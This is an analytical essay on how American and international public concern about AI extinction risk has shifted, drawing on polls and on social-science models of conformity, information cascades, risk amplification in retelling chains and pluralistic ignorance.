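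The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, which helps show how seriously people mean their answers. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.64 between people's two answers about AI's expected impact on the country, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no relation. For how often they used AI, a factual question, the correlation was 0.66. Some people will have changed their habits between interviews, but the comparison suggests that attitudes to AI in general are more than guesses made up on the spot. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and answers on a subject that people rarely think about could well be less stable.

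In the same survey, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose quickly, from 49% to 61% in those four months, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. People became more opposed to local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI, which fits Jain and Yank-Jacobs' explanation better than their own evidence does.

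The gap between concern and priority does not seem to have narrowed by September. Gallup's technology category rose from under 0.5% to 1%, but in a poll of around a thousand people, that is a change from fewer than five people to about ten. If YouGov's measure of concern rose to 50% or more at about the same time, the gap grew. In October, two weeks before the midterm elections, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported on another poll in which a majority viewed AI negatively, but that result does not show how high a priority AI is for them.

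### Other countries

Most international surveys cover AI in general, so they can show how positive or negative people in different countries feel about AI, but hardly ever how much they fear extinction. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) covered 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

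In the United States, heavy users of AI are less likely than non-users to expect harm from it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Differences in concern between wealthy and poorer countries don't show that using AI makes people fear it, because these countries differ in many other respects, including how much their people think they have to lose.

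On extinction, the American pattern seems to reverse again. Frequent users of AI were more concerned than non-users in YouGov's April 2023 poll, and at the end of 2024 MarketingProfs reported that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone. Someone might use a chatbot every day, expect AI to benefit the country on balance, and still worry more than other people that it will cause human extinction. A country's enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to how many of its people fear extinction.

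Britain allows the closest comparison with the United States. The share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to YouGov figures in New Humanist. YouGov found a similar share of Americans, 16%, two years later. In 2024 surveys that asked people to name causes themselves, 9% of Britons and 15% of Americans named AI. Awareness may have been lower in Britain, but the gap could also come from polling methods, since only Rethink Priorities, which ran the British survey, reports adjusting its answers to match the population.

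More recent British figures are about AI in general. In April, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 24% thought it was positive for humanity, and 43% expected to use it in future. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported more worry in September, after the same week of warnings that Americans had heard.

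The share of Australians who thought the risks of AI to society outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Pew's American figure hardly moved over the same two years. Australians may have turned against AI later than Americans did. The format could also matter, because the Lowy Institute offers only two answers. Someone who moves from mildly hopeful to mildly worried has to change answers in its poll, but can stay at "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's.

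### Which movements are firm

YouGov and the Observatory, which found increases in awareness of and concern about extinction, both use opt-in panels. Pew and Annenberg, which sample at random, found that general attitudes to AI stayed flat during periods when the other two recorded increases. People may have become more afraid of extinction without becoming more negative about AI as a whole. The increases could also reflect who volunteers for the opt-in panels.

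Polls from the first half of 2025 give some reason to doubt YouGov's volunteer samples. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of YouGov's respondents who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% to 47%. Pew asked a similar question, but its figure went from 51% in August 2024 to 50% in June 2025. Pew's middle answer may have hidden some movement, but probably not 13 points. Concern about extinction among YouGov's respondents recovered in the same months, so part of that recovery may reflect who was answering.

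The evidence that awareness has grown is stronger, because the increase is too large to be sampling error and continued for more than three and a half years. The evidence is stronger still for the 2023 jump on Pew's general question and for the rise in opposition to data centres, which Annenberg found by interviewing largely the same people twice. Concern about extinction probably reached a new high in September 2026, but most of the evidence for that comes from the weeks right after a warning that received heavy news coverage.

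## From whom do people learn what to think about AI risk?

Most people whose concern rose in September 2026 had heard that a researcher had resigned in alarm, that another researcher agreed with him, and that senators were taking both seriously, but they had not seen an AI do anything dangerous.

On many subjects, people can check what they hear against their own experience. Henrich's *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001) describes a farmer who sows a small patch with a new variety of wheat, compares its yield with that of his usual variety, and switches if the new one does much better. People cannot test claims about human extinction this way, because no one would be left to learn from the result, and an uneventful year is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

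The arguments are also hard to check. To judge whether capable AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, a person needs to know how companies train these systems and what their safety tests can detect. Researchers who know all this still disagree, so a year of study might not settle the question for a layperson. Most people therefore have to decide whom to believe.

### Watching, listening and copying

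In the early 1960s, the psychologist Albert Bandura had children watch an adult punch and kick an inflatable doll. Many later did the same, although nobody rewarded them. In a later version, children who saw the adult punished copied him less. But when the experimenters offered them rewards for showing what he had done, they could copy him as well as the other children could. Bandura concluded that people can learn something just by observing it, and that whether they act on it depends partly on what they have seen happen to others.

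If the same is true of opinions, some of the growth in awareness may come from people who already believed in the risk and became willing to say so once they saw newspapers treat Geoffrey Hinton's warning with respect. Polls can't distinguish these people from those who had only recently heard of the risk.

Bandura's children saw the adult for themselves, but much political news reaches people second-hand. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld developed this idea into the two-step flow of communication. According to Katz's *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), "ideas often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders", who pass them on to less active people. An opinion leader may be an ordinary person, such as a sister whose family asks her about the news because she follows it.

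Katz reviewed several studies and considered the hypothesis largely confirmed. Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, wrote that most later studies had refuted or severely qualified it. He also objected that researchers in this tradition looked for short-term changes in attitude, and so overlooked the media's power to decide which subjects the public pays attention to. Both sides could be right about AI. News coverage might determine whether and how much people think about extinction, while friends and relatives influence whether they favour a pause.

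The two steps are also less distinct than they were in the 1940s. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X, where anyone could read it without needing a journalist or a well-informed relative to pass it on. ControlAI still relies on something like the second step when it pays established video creators to talk about extinction. The creators reach far more people than the group's own channel does, but their reach doesn't show whether viewers trust them more than they would trust ControlAI.

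Neither theory predicts which view people will adopt when they hear several. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, proposed in 1985 that people copy selectively. Henrich describes three biases in this copying.

A content bias, also called a direct bias, is a tendency to adopt or reject an idea because of its content. The claim that machines could kill everyone is short and frightening, which may help it spread. It also resembles the plot of many films, which may make it easier to picture or easier to dismiss.

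Prestige bias is the tendency to copy successful people, even in matters unrelated to their success. Henrich gives the example of Americans who wear a cologne or shave their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan does. Hinton earned his prestige through AI research, which gives people some reason to listen to him about AI. Steve Wozniak is famous for building personal computers in the 1970s, but his signature on the 2023 letter calling for a pause may also have swayed people.

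Conformist bias is the tendency to adopt the majority view more often than you would by copying people at random. If 70% of people hold a view, someone who copies a person at random has a 70% chance of adopting it, and a conformist has a higher chance.

### How conformity and content change the share who hold a view

A tutorial called *Model 5* derives Boyd and Richerson's formula for conformity. A share *p* of the population holds a view, and each person looks at three others chosen at random. If all three hold the view, the person adopts it, and if none do, she doesn't. If two do, she adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. D measures the strength of conformity. When D is 0, her chance of adopting the view equals the share of the three who hold it, and when D is 1, she always follows the majority.

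Multiplying each of these probabilities by how often the case arises gives the share who hold the view in the next round:

p' = p³ + 3p²(1−p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1−p)²(1/3 − D/3),

which simplifies to

p' = p + D·p(1−p)(2p−1).

Content bias needs only one other person. Suppose that everyone meets somebody at random and may change her mind if they disagree. B is the probability that someone without the view adopts it on meeting someone who has it, minus the probability that someone with the view drops it on meeting someone who hasn't. Since a share p(1−p) of the population is in each of these positions,

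p' = p + B·p(1−p).

Henrich uses the same formula for prestige bias, because B also rises if the people who hold the view are admired.

In August 2026, 34% of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents named AI as a possible cause of extinction, so 0.34 is a natural starting point. Nobody has measured D or B for views about AI. With the invented values D = 0.3 and B = 0.2, one round of conformity alone gives

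0.34 + 0.3 × 0.34 × 0.66 × (−0.32) ≈ 0.32,

and content bias alone gives

0.34 + 0.2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.38.

Adding both changes to the starting share gives about 0.36. The table's second row shows the same calculation for a view that 66% of people already hold.

| Share now | After conformity alone | After content bias alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

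Content bias adds about 4.5 percentage points in both rows, while conformity subtracts about 2 in the upper row and adds about 2 in the lower one. When 34% of people hold a view, only 27% of random groups of three contain a majority for it, so someone who follows the majority of her three friends is less likely to adopt it than someone who copies one friend at random. When 66% hold the view, 73% of such groups have a majority for it, and conformity helps it spread. A campaign could therefore use the same message for years, making slow progress while its view is in the minority and then gaining supporters much faster. Below a certain share, the view may even die out.

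Adding the two effects is the simplest way to combine them, but Henrich gives conformity a weight between 0 and 1 and the other biases the remaining weight. With a conformity weight of 0.3 and the same content bias of 0.2, the share in the upper row would rise to 0.35 instead of 0.36.

The larger difficulty is choosing *p*. People can only copy opinions they can see, and few people list possible causes of extinction. If they notice worry instead, the share is higher, about 45% on YouGov's question in April 2026. People who don't worry may think they are in the minority if they read that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. People's friends aren't a random sample either. At an AI safety organisation, almost everyone may believe in the risk, so conformity would strengthen the belief there while weakening it elsewhere.

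The formula may also understate conformity when opinion is almost evenly divided. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that learners who see only three others often misjudge which view has a majority, whereas people in experiments can be surprisingly good at detecting majorities near 50%. A widely reported poll would make the majority even easier to detect.

Henrich's evidence that copying matters is that new practices usually spread slowly at first and then speed up. In two Iowa farming communities, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of farmers and only six more to reach 99%. If each farmer had relied on his own trials, adoption would have been fastest at the beginning, when the most farmers had yet to switch. Most of the more than 3,000 studies of how innovations spread found a similar pattern.

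The apparent acceleration in awareness of AI extinction risk is poor evidence that people copy one another. News coverage grew over the same period, and awareness would also accelerate if millions of people reacted separately to the same headlines. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* makes a similar point in its title. To find out whether people conform, researchers have to know what each person saw before changing her mind.

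### What survives retelling

In the formulas, a person either holds a view or doesn't. But the argument that AI poses an extinction risk has many parts, and someone who passes it on may leave out most of them.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tested this with triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. They formed 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six news articles for and against triclosan, then discussed it with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded every conversation and tracked 61 pieces of information from one conversation to the next.

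In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them came up in the next conversation, and only three, all distorted, came up in the last. Participants added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also diverged, so that one came to focus on breastfeeding and another on protests by Greenpeace. On average, 53% of what came up in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's. By the tenth conversation, this had risen to 87%.

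The general verdict on triclosan lasted better. Researchers marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and found that negative statements died out more slowly than positive ones. Speakers slanted the message towards their own opinion, though the correlation was weak (0.25), and listeners' concern moved towards the slant of what they heard. In the model that Moussaïd and colleagues built from these results, each listener goes about 45% of the way. A man whose concern is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and who hears a message in which 80% of the slanted statements are negative, ends up at

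0.3 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.3) ≈ 0.53.

He doesn't have to remember a single fact about triclosan for this to happen.

An argument is especially easy to lose in retelling because it depends on several steps. After the first two positions in the chains, each piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every retelling. If an argument for extinction risk has five steps and each faces that chance independently, the probability that all five survive is about 33% after one retelling (0.8⁵) and less than 4% after three (0.8¹⁵). The real odds may be better, since a listener who understands an argument can work out a missing step. The simple claim that AI is dangerous is more likely to survive because it has only one part. People could therefore come to support a pause without ever hearing why a more capable AI might be harder to control.

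In a follow-up study, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), 146 people formed single links in such a chain. They read articles about triclosan and wrote a message informing someone else, some of them after a stress test. Neutral statements made up 55% of the articles but 44% of the messages from unstressed participants. Of the statements that took a side, about 80% were negative in the articles and 77% in those messages. These participants mostly dropped neutral material and kept the slant, without making it more negative. The articles moved their concern 43% of the way towards the articles' slant, close to the earlier estimate, but moved the concern of stressed participants only 23% of the way.

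Psychologists call dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic "dread risks". AI extinction resembles nuclear accidents in this respect. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared seven chains of written messages about nuclear energy with seven about food additives, which people dread less. Each chain started with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Over the full length of the chains, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives.

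Jagiello and Hills also gave the original balanced articles to some of the participants who were sixth in their chain. These people passed on more new information and distorted less of it, but their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than those at the start of the chain. Their messages were also not significantly less negative than those of people who had not seen the articles, though with seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Knowing more about the subject beforehand did make people less susceptible to negative messages. Similarly, Kestin and Soares found that the Harvard talk changed the risk estimates of newcomers more than those of people already familiar with AI risk.

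Retelling can make people less alarmed as well as more. In simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, a balanced message became negative in a group that was already concerned and positive in a group that wasn't. If the same happens with views about AI, conversation would tend to make groups of worried Americans more worried and groups of enthusiasts more enthusiastic. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an online game in which players could send their neighbours danger or safety signals. When disaster was coming, false safety signals spread further than true warnings in the first round. Warnings spread further in later rounds, presumably because players had learned from the first disaster. People couldn't learn from extinction in this way, but smaller accidents with AI might teach them something similar.

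These experiments show that a slant can outlast the facts behind it, but none of them used a message about AI. Researchers could test in an afternoon, with a few dozen volunteers and some news articles, whether a warning of extinction would keep its slant as well as a warning about nuclear energy does.

### Whom people trust about AI

People are unlikely to take reassurance about AI from the executives who sell it. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none at all. Those leaders are rich and successful, which suggests that prestige alone doesn't decide whom people copy.

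Distrust of company leaders could also weaken their warnings. When the head of an AI company says that the technology could kill everyone, a sceptic may take it as advertising for how powerful his product is. An employee who resigns in protest has given up a salary, so it is harder to accuse him of selling something. That may be part of why Coxon's warning spread. But the Quinnipiac question covered only company leaders, so it does not show whether people trust researchers who resign more than those who stay, or how either group compares with other scientists or with friends. Trust in politicians probably depends on the listener's party.

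People may also ask whether anyone like them is worried. Most of the best-known people who warn of extinction are men, but one survey found little sign that this makes women think the subject isn't for them. *Study Report*, an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked about 16 possible problems with AI, including superintelligence, lost jobs and fake content. Women were slightly more concerned on average than men. The survey didn't test messages from men or women, so it can't rule out that female messengers would persuade more women than male ones would.

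The same survey indirectly supports the idea that people pick up a general verdict on AI rather than separate arguments. People who worried about one of the 16 problems tended to worry about the others, even those that had little to do with it. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. We would expect this if people mostly learned that AI was good or bad and answered each question accordingly. But they could also have thought about each problem and found them all worrying, and some people choose higher numbers on any scale.

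### Does talking about AI make people more afraid of it?

No published study appears to have traced concern about AI from one person to another. To do that, researchers would need to interview the same people several times, ask whom they talk to about AI, and interview those people too. They could then see whether people with worried friends tend to become worried later, or whether worried people choose one another as friends.

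The closest survey evidence is from Germany. In June 2023, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over. The questions included whether they had discussed AI with friends or acquaintances, whether they had recently seen or heard something about it in the media, and whether they feared it would become uncontrollable. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used a statistical model to estimate how much each answer helps to predict the others. Having talked about AI with friends explained about 1% of the variation in fear of uncontrollable AI, and recent media exposure explained 0.1%.

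These numbers don't rule out social learning, because the survey asked only whether people had talked about AI, not what their friends had said. Suppose half of the conversations were with worried friends and made people more afraid, while the other half were with enthusiasts and made them less afraid. Talking about AI would then have almost no average effect on fear, even if every listener had adopted their friend's opinion. The media question has the same problem, and if nearly everyone had seen some news about AI that summer, there were also few unexposed people to compare them with. The results do count against the idea that any conversation about AI spreads fear.

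*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) examined online posts about chatbots and found writers telling one another to "check the discussion" or "see what others are saying". It concludes that concern becomes more salient as it circulates. The posts show that people look to others when they interpret the risks of AI. They can't show whether readers became more worried, because people who change their minds after reading a discussion usually don't post about it. People who write about chatbots are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

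### Does using AI make people more afraid of it?

Direct experience is the main alternative to learning from other people. Nobody can experience extinction and then describe it, but anyone can use a chatbot, notice that it writes better than they expected, and wonder what the next one will do. That might be why 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction in YouGov's April 2023 poll, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

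Both groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, at 70% and 69%, so the users weren't just more anxious people. Age probably explains part of the difference in concern about AI, because younger people were more likely to try new tools, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But age can't easily explain all of the 26-point gap. Even if every frequent user had been under 30 and every non-user 65 or over, the age difference would have produced a gap of only about 30 points, and the two groups can hardly have been that far apart in age.

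Interest in AI is a more serious alternative explanation. People who often used AI in April 2023 had probably also read about it, followed people who worked on it, and heard of the open letter calling for a pause. Their concern could have come from those sources rather than from using a chatbot. YouGov interviewed each person only once, so its survey also can't rule out that some people tried the tools because a warning had made them curious.

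Experience with AI can also reassure people. In the German survey, the best predictor of fear that AI would become uncontrollable was whether people believed it would make everyday life easier. Cremaschi and colleagues estimated that 64% of people who strongly disagreed that it would make life easier strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. The belief may come from using AI, but it may equally come from a general liking for technology. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey in the United States, heavy users of AI were less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country.

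A chatbot that plans a holiday in ten seconds is evidence that AI is useful and becoming more capable. But its user still has to rely on other people to learn whether a far more capable system would remain under human control, because the holiday plan can't show her that.

An experiment could separate the effect of using AI from that of being interested in it. Researchers would recruit people who had never used AI, give a randomly chosen group a few months of free access and a reason to use it, and ask everyone about extinction before and afterwards. If concern rose more among the new users than among the others, using AI would itself be a source of concern. In Travis M.'s survey, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned than others, which suggests that any such effect might be small. But only one of the 403 participants claimed to know nothing about AI,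 so there was almost no one to compare the rest with.

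## Could public opinion on AI risk shift suddenly?

Opinions that pass from person to person may take years to spread, but they can also change within weeks. In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Seth Herd argues that opinions could change this quickly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can. Herd thinks a few alarmed people could change many minds very quickly, as they did with COVID in early 2020.

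Herd suspects that most people who dismiss extinction risk don't expect anything much more capable than a chatbot to arrive soon. If they saw an AI pursue goals of its own, they would lose their main reason for not worrying, and the most alarmed would tell their friends. People who already find the idea frightening wouldn't need to change their beliefs, but the danger would feel more urgent to them.

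Herd credits the COVID comparison to the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and cites no polls to support it. In early 2020 people were getting new evidence almost every day, including deaths in their own cities and orders to stay at home, so millions could have become alarmed without anyone persuading them. COVID therefore suggests that opinion can change within weeks when the evidence is overwhelming, but it doesn't show that a few worried people can change opinion that quickly when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for extinction from AI. Whether they can depends on how people respond to one another, and social scientists have several theories about that.

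### How one person can decide whether everyone speaks out

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people standing in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

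If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The model applies to any choice between two actions whose consequences for a person depend on how many other people choose each. An engineer at an AI company might fear extinction but keep quiet until twenty colleagues have spoken up, because the company can't easily fire all of them. A senator might want to back a pause, but only if others in her party do too.

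Let *r* be the share of people who have spoken out so far, and F(*r*) the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. The share who have spoken out in the next round is then

r' = F(r),

and the process stops when F(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter tried this with thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people out of 100. The result depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary. If it is 12, the process stops at about four people. If it is 13, it carries on until practically everyone has joined. The jump comes at about 12.2, and a pollster who measured only the average would see no difference between the two crowds.

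Chance alone can produce differences this large. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% will have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1% to join them, which means about half of all crowds produce at most one rioter. Friendships can also change who joins. If 48 of 100 people have joined, someone with a threshold of 50% stays out. But if she gives her friends' behaviour double weight, and 15 of her 20 friends are among the 48, she counts 63 out of 120 as having joined, or 52.5%, and joins as well.

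Two countries with identical poll results could therefore react very differently to the same warning. The 2023 extinction statement did not start a mass movement, but that is only weak evidence that a similar statement would fail today. Granovetter suggests that the model may be especially useful where most people clearly favour an action but nobody takes it, which roughly describes AI regulation in American polls.

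The same sensitivity makes the model poor at forecasting. Cascade models became popular as explanations of the Arab Spring, as Slee recounts in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), but thresholds that fit an uprising are easy to find once it has happened. To predict an uprising, a researcher would have to know people's thresholds in advance, and people may not know their own.

Thresholds also govern what people do in public, which may differ from what they believe. If thousands of people who already feared extinction began saying so in the same month, politicians would notice a sudden change, even though anonymous polls might show almost no increase in concern.

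### When people follow others against their own evidence

In Granovetter's model, people wait for others because they would be worse off acting alone. They might also follow others because they think the others know something they don't. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, show that rational people who do this can all make the same mistake.

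Suppose that people decide one after another whether to support an AI pause, and that supporting it is the right choice. Each person starts out thinking both choices are equally likely to be right. Each also has some private evidence, perhaps an article she has read, that points to the right choice 70% of the time. She can see what the people before her chose, but not why.

The first person follows her own evidence. The second can infer that evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. After two people, the possibilities are as follows.

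| Choices of the first two people | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.595 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.195 |
| One right and one wrong | ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

If the first two agree, the third person should copy them even when her own evidence points the other way, because their choices together outweigh it. Her choice then reveals nothing about her evidence, so the fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position she was. This is an informational cascade. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person decides as if she were the first.

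A cascade eventually begins, and the probability that it is wrong is 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. Someone who relied only on her own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, so a million people who watch one another do only slightly better than one person alone. If 11 of them each voted using only their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

Such a cascade is fragile because it rests on the evidence of the first one or two people, however many have joined since. A new public report that is slightly less reliable than one person's private evidence can make the next person consult her own evidence. In a New Mexico village that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided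 it tasted worse.

Regular public evidence makes wrong cascades less likely. If private evidence is right 75% of the time and nobody publishes anything, about 81% of cascades are right. That rises to 86% with an average of one public report per thousand people, and to 98% with ten per thousand. The reports have to be right more often than wrong, and they have to be independent, so ten articles about the same resignation would count as one.

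The public reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation looks rather like the start of a cascade. Many people who knew little about AI safety could see that two insiders, Coxon and Evan Hubinger, agreed. The cascade model assumes that people see only each other's choices, though, and Coxon and Hubinger could also give reasons. Reasons should make a cascade less likely to spread a false belief, if people pass them on. But the experiments on retelling suggest that most reasons get lost, so someone at the end of a long chain may be nearly as badly informed as the people in the model.

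### Why one contact may not be enough

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, each person sees what everyone before her did. In practice, people mostly see what their friends and colleagues do, and how far a behaviour spreads depends on how many of them it takes to persuade someone. The sociologist Damon Centola calls a behaviour a complex contagion if people usually adopt it only after several of their contacts have. News is a simple contagion, because people need to hear it only once. Demanding or contested behaviour tends to be complex. You might learn from a single post that a researcher has resigned, but want to see several people you respect support an AI pause before you risk arguing for one at work.

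Simple contagions spread fastest through acquaintances in distant places, but complex ones need friends who know one another. In a large ring of people, for example, each person might know the two nearest people on each side and speak out once two of their contacts have. If two neighbours speak out, the person next to them knows both and joins in. The next person along knows two of these three and joins too, and so on around the whole ring. If each person's four contacts were instead scattered at random, hardly anyone would know both of the first two speakers, and the behaviour would stop there.

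Centola tested this in 2010 by placing about 1,500 volunteers in online health communities. Everyone in a given community had the same number of contacts, but in some communities those contacts also knew one another (clustered networks), and in others the contacts were random. After a few people signed up for a health forum, others followed, and on average 54% of people in the clustered networks joined, compared with 38% in the random ones. Joining a forum takes little effort and offends nobody, so the effect could well be stronger for a contested opinion about AI, but the experiment can't confirm that.

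A post like Coxon's is well suited to spreading awareness, which people can pick up from a single contact. It may do much less to build public support for a pause. Support may be a complex contagion, meaning that people adopt it only after hearing it from several others, and someone who sees the same post five times has still heard from only one person. In that case, support would probably spread through one close-knit group at a time, such as a church or a profession. Opinion within each group might shift within weeks, while national polls showed a slow, steady rise.

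### The smoke-filled room and the missing fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room and then let smoke in. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it made them cough.

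The samples were small. The 10% was one person out of ten, according to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, so the true rate might be as high as 45%. But if students in groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as students alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25³, or less than 2%. Five of the eight groups stayed silent, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

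The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group wrongly believe that the others don't share their view. Each student is uneasy but tries to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, and takes the others' calm faces as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The podcast Skeptoid cites a study of video recordings from three places in which bystanders intervened in about 90% of real public conflicts, and were most likely to do so when many people were present. But a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the students could tell themselves that the smoke was steam. Extinction risk is more like the smoke, because a colleague who seems calm might be hiding her fear or have good reasons not to be afraid.

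In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares people who worry about AI to the students in the smoke. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But an alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. Yudkowsky believes that people who see smoke hesitate because they fear embarrassment, though they think it's because they aren't sure there is a fire.

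He expects no equivalent for AI. Experts don't agree on any event that would mean AGI is close, so whatever happens, a person who reacts will risk looking foolish. His prediction has held up fairly well so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and that most people didn't draw that conclusion when AI succeeded at each of them. It suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm, if people agreed beforehand what it would mean. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but no such agreement existed.

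Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that embarrassment makes people underreact but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in her seat even though an alarm was also ringing. People often ignore alarms or wait for someone to lead them out. If everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one can't give them common knowledge that it is time to leave.

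Grace thinks an alarm helps more modestly, by giving a nervous person something to point to besides her own judgement. If she says only that she smells smoke, others may tell her she is imagining it. She can avoid that reply by pointing to a ringing alarm. There are already many small alarms of this kind for AI. A worried person can cite a survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe, or show a friend what the latest model can do. Grace thinks societies usually come to recognise dangers through such evidence, through argument, and through a few people who accept the embarrassment of speaking first, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

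Yudkowsky argues that people won't respond to AI risk until something makes it acceptable for everyone to respond, and that nothing will. Grace expects people to respond one by one. The record since 2022 fits her account better. Awareness of extinction risk rose in every wave of the Existential Risk Observatory's survey, and scientists, then company employees, then senators spoke publicly about it, though no single event settled the argument. But Yudkowsky was mainly worried about whether people would act in time, and a steady rise in awareness doesn't show whether they will. Even Grace doesn't think the gradual process is obviously adequate.

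### Do people know how many others are worried?

If many Americans privately fear extinction from AI and think that few others do, correcting their mistake could start a sudden shift in public opinion. To test for this, a pollster needs to ask people whether they are worried and what percentage of Americans they think would say they are. If 45% are worried and the average guess is 25%, people are underestimating how common the worry is, which is a form of pluralistic ignorance. If the average guess is instead 60%, people who aren't worried may be the ones keeping quiet.

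Research on related subjects suggests that the first result is more likely. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked about 500 Americans how many generations ahead their moral concern reached, up to 50. A separate group of about 500 guessed what other Americans would say. The average answer was 28 generations, and the average guess was 21. When the question was how many generations elected officials should consider, the average answer was 16 and the average guess was 13.

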